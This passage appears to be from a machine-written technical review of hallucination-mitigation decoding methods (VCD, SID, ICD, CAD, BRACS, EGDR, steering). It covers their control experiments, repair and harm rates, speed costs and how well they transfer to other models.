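|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.523 | 0.639 | 0.691 |
| Average Δ, hallucinated "yes" | +3.32 | −0.17 | +1.61 |
| Average Δ, correct "yes" | +3.60 | −0.06 | +3.11 |
| Hallucinated answers pushed further towards "yes" | 96.5% | 25.7% | 79.7% |
| POPE accuracy with the method | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.9% |
| POPE accuracy with the method's average Δ on every question | 86.5% | 84.9% | 86.4% |

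VCD's AUC is statistically indistinguishable from chance. SID's AUC is above 0.5, but only because it pushes correct answers towards "yes" more strongly than hallucinated ones. It still pushes most hallucinated answers in that direction. ICD pushes in the right direction on average, but its shifts are tiny compared with the model's median margin of 3.16.

A low AUC could also mean that the test is too insensitive to detect a selective correction, so the researchers tried it on a correction they had built to be selective. They trained a classifier on the model's hidden states to predict whether the object was present, and used its estimate to make "yes" less likely for absent objects. This correction had an AUC of 0.88 to 0.89, so the test can detect a useful correction, and the model's hidden states contain the information needed for one. Much of that information also remains in the degraded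 runs, so subtracting one run from the other largely cancels it.

The last row of the table comes from another control, which replaces each question's Δ with the method's average. That average contains no information about any particular image. The replacement improved accuracy for VCD and SID and barely changed it for ICD. The best constant reached 86.9%, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, but the researchers found it by trying values on the same questions, which inflates its score slightly.

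The control with the average matters because the AUC covers only questions that the model answered "yes", while VCD's additional correct answers come from changing "no" to "yes". If VCD were good at finding overlooked objects, its individual shifts should have done better than their average on the full set of questions, but they did worse.

The evidence against SID is less complete. Whether the answer is hallucinated explains under 3% of the variation in SID's shifts, which Bendre and colleagues conclude is too weak a relationship to be useful. But that percentage is low partly because only 7% of the "yes" answers are hallucinated. If hallucinated and non-hallucinated answers were equally common and their shifts followed bell curves of equal width, the same AUC would correspond to about 11%. SID may therefore contain a weak signal that its overall push towards "yes" obscures.

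### Replacing the contrast with noise

POPE answers depend mostly on one word, so Bendre and colleagues also tested captions, using 500 COCO images and three models, including two from 2025. The table gives the percentage of captions with an invented object. Every row except greedy decoding uses sampling, and VCD and SID include the constraint at β = 0.1.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
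|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding was best on every model. Adding a contrast to the constraint made the result worse in five of six cases. The exception was SID on LLaVA.

The noise control tests whether the specific contrast values matter. It keeps the constraint but replaces the contrastive term with random numbers of the same average and spread. On LLaVA, averaged over three runs, noise matched to VCD gave 51.4%, compared with 57.2% for VCD itself, and noise matched to SID gave 51.5%, compared with 51.8% for SID.

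The paper describes drawing this control's noise independently at each step, but not whether each candidate token gets its own value. If all tokens shared one value, the softmax would cancel it, leaving only the constraint. In either case, a method without information about the image matched or beat the contrast.

Bendre and colleagues also found that, among the object words the models wrote, contrast raised the scores of hallucinated words more often than it lowered them. This evidence is weaker than it appears because, if contrast was active while the model wrote, the words it raised were more likely to end up in the caption. The top ten candidates at each step are a fairer test. Among these, SID on LLaVA behaved as intended, raising the scores of 58.7% of the real objects and lowering those of 61.2% of the hallucinated ones. But in seven of the nine combinations of model and method, contrast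 moved the scores of most real and most hallucinated objects in the same direction.

The caption scores don't include recall, so some of greedy decoding's advantage could come from mentioning fewer objects. The question-by-question analysis also covers only one 7-billion-parameter model.

### How far the criticism extends

Other experiments suggest that contrast can sometimes beat greedy decoding on captions. Jana and colleagues tested a method that contrasts the normal prediction with one made without the image. With greedy decoding, it lowered Qwen-VL-Chat's share of captions with an invented object from 46.6% to 41.4%, while recall fell by 2.8 points. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, however, it raised the share from 47.8% to 56.8%.

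M3ID also removes the image but increases the contrast as the caption grows. In tests by Alvi and colleagues, it lowered LLaVA's share from 53.0% to 49.5%, while average caption length fell only from 96 to 94 words. VCD lowered the share to 51.5% in the same tests, but a slightly larger share of the objects mentioned were invented. The two critical studies covered neither M3ID nor the image-free contrast, so the gains from both still need to be checked against a noise control. HALMES also improved captions with contrast by choosing the steps at which to apply it.

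The criticism applies only partly to text. As noted earlier, less random sampling can't explain CAD's gains on altered passages, and open questions have no "yes" for a method to favour. But CAD does push in one direction, towards whatever the passage makes more likely, even if the passage is wrong.

Contrastive methods have limited benefit on ordinary questions. Jiang and colleagues compared five of them with greedy decoding on four question sets and four base models, or 16 comparisons per method. By exact match, CAD and CoCoA never beat greedy decoding. COIECD beat it once, AdaCAD four times and ARR eight times. Some of the losses come from changes in answer length.

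Steering and attention methods are more often compared with greedy decoding. The attention method in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B captions with an invented object from 47.9% under greedy decoding to 24.2%. For the 13B version, the share fell from 44.3% to 23.8%. The F1 score stayed close to the best of the methods compared, so the captions probably lost little content.

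*Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that its method raised the total score on four MME tests (existence, count, position and colour) from 605 to 660 with greedy decoding, but only from 612 to 629 with nucleus sampling. Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so less randomness can't explain the larger gain either, although a change in the balance of "yes" and "no" answers could.

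For steering, the equivalent of the noise control is a random vector of the same length. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates the hidden state within a plane, reports a similar test for refusal. Replacing one of the plane's two directions with a random one weakened control over refusal in most models, though it barely affected Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Direction therefore usually matters for refusal, but hallucination needs its own test because a vector can change how often a model refuses without making its statements more accurate.

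A purely random vector may also be too weak a control. *SteerCheck* (2026) examines which controls researchers need before crediting an effect to the direction they have labelled. It considers a comparison vector built by the same procedure but with random signs, which can capture general features of the examples, such as their topic or format, without consistently separating true from false.

### Repair rate and harm rate

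A change in accuracy is the difference between the errors that a method fixes and those that it introduces. Two rates separate them:

repair rate = wrong answers that become right / answers that were wrong

harm rate = right answers that become wrong / answers that were right

If a is the accuracy before the correction, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × repair rate − a × harm rate

Suppose that a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and two methods each raise the total to 830:

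| Method | Repaired | Spoiled | Net gain | Repair rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 200 | 10 of 800 | 30 | 20% | 1.25% |
| B | 130 of 200 | 100 of 800 | 30 | 65% | 12.5% |

Both methods raise accuracy by three points, but B spoils ten times as many correct answers, which matters more as the model improves. If the model were already right 95% of the time, and each method still corrected wrong answers and spoiled correct ones at the same rates, A would lower accuracy by about 0.2 points and B by 8.6. A method tuned on a weak model can therefore harm a better one.

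The scores from Yin and colleagues imply that, on COCO's random questions, VCD corrected at least 34% of the wrong answers and made at least 3.3% of the right ones wrong. On GQA's adversarial questions, it corrected at least 17% of the wrong answers and made at least 7.5% of the right ones wrong. The true rates may be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

Steering can also do a lot of harm that doesn't show up in an average. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports, citing earlier work, that a standard steering vector moves behaviour in the wrong direction on 30–50% of inputs. In the paper's own experiments, the vector had the wrong sign in most layers on three of four tasks. These figures measure only direction, and a small push the wrong way may leave the answer unchanged. Huang recommends counting corrections and new errors separately for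 systems that revise their drafts, and doing the same would help here.

### What a fair test needs

Each of these alternative explanations calls for a specific comparison:

| Other explanation for a gain | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| Sampling became less random | Greedy decoding with no correction, and sampling with the constraint only |
| The balance of answers changed | The method's average shift applied to every question |
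| Any disturbance would have helped | Noise or a random vector of the same size |
| The method intervened more often | The same correction at the same firing rate, but at other steps |
| The model said less | Recall and length, or coverage if the model may decline |
| The model followed its source blindly | Passages that are wrong or lack the answer |

For a fair comparison, a random vector must have the same length as the real one and act on the same layers and steps. If a method has both a gate and a variable strength, the versions compared must match in the size of their corrections as well as in how often the gate fires.

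The main methods have passed only some of these tests. Jana and colleagues compared BRACS with greedy decoding and reported recall, so neither reduced randomness nor a large loss of content explains its better captions. They did not test a random direction of the same size or compare the gated and ungated versions at the same average strength. BRACS's gains on POPE also came with more "yes" answers, so those gains need the average-shift control. Alvi and colleagues compared EGDR with both greedy decoding and a gate that fires at the same rate. They reported caption length but not how many real objects the captions covered.

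ARR has been tested against greedy decoding. It has also been tested with wrong passages, where it kept more correct answers than the other contrastive methods. Its gains vary widely by model, so evaluations should report exact match along with answer length.

### Speed

A second run of the network usually slows decoding the most. Jana and colleagues estimate that it roughly halves speed if the two runs happen in sequence. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, BRACS generated 22.1 tokens per second, 80% of the speed of greedy decoding. They also report that BRACS was 1.3 times as fast as the competing methods on average, so those methods ran at about 60% of greedy speed, somewhat faster than the estimated half.

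EGDR adds much less latency than BRACS. Alvi and colleagues measured 14.60 milliseconds per token with EGDR and 14.29 without steering, an increase of about 2%. EGDR edits a single layer, whereas BRACS makes a calculation in each of 16 layers.

*CRoPS* (2026) compares several methods for vision-language models in one setting:

| Method | Time in seconds | Relative to sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 215 | 1.0 |
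| SID | 510 | 2.4 |
| VCD | 550 | 2.6 |
| CRoPS | 652 | 3.0 |
| OPERA, a form of beam search | 1,947 | 9.1 |

CRoPS was slower than both SID and VCD, although the paper describes its running time as comparable to or lower than that of existing methods. Running the extra passes in parallel could reduce the delay, but not the amount of computation.

These figures don't include preparation. Huang notes that applying a steering vector may take little compute even when the search over layers and strengths took a lot. That search is worthwhile for a system that answers millions of questions, but perhaps not for one that answers a few hundred.

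### Access and transfer to other models

Most of these methods can't run on a closed model that returns only text. Jiang and colleagues list this as a limitation of ARR, which needs the model's full predictions with and without the passage. They give GPT-4 and Claude as examples of such models. The company that runs the model could use any of the methods, but outside researchers couldn't repeat its tests.

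Even with an open model, the settings have to suit that particular model. BRACS uses different thresholds and layers for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat. Jana and colleagues expect that stronger models may need a new choice of layers. EGDR is even more sensitive to the choice of layer. On LLaVA-1.5-7B's calibration questions, its F1 was 82.1 with the edit at layer 27 and 88.6 at layer 30, but dropped 16 points to 72.4 at layer 31.

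Alvi and colleagues repeated the whole calibration for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a newer model. EGDR lowered the share of the model's captions that contained an invented object from 30.0% to 24.5%, a much smaller improvement than on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The calibration procedure worked on the newer model too, but that model made fewer errors to begin with.

Most evidence comes from small models. Yin and colleagues tested vision-language models and Jiang and colleagues tested text models, both with up to 13 billion parameters. Some 2026 papers include newer models. Li and colleagues tested SAKED on InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL as well as three models from 2023. *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends its tests to Qwen3-VL-4B and two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, but the largest of these has 7 billion parameters.

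Results from such models may not carry over to much larger ones. In the captions that Bendre and colleagues tested, greedy decoding produced an invented object 50.0% of the time with LLaVA-1.5-7B, but only 22.8% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When a model is more accurate, a correction has fewer errors to fix and can make more correct answers wrong. In one of the few tests at a larger scale, DeCoRe's correction reduced the share of Llama-3-70B-Instruct's answers that were both true and informative by 17 points.
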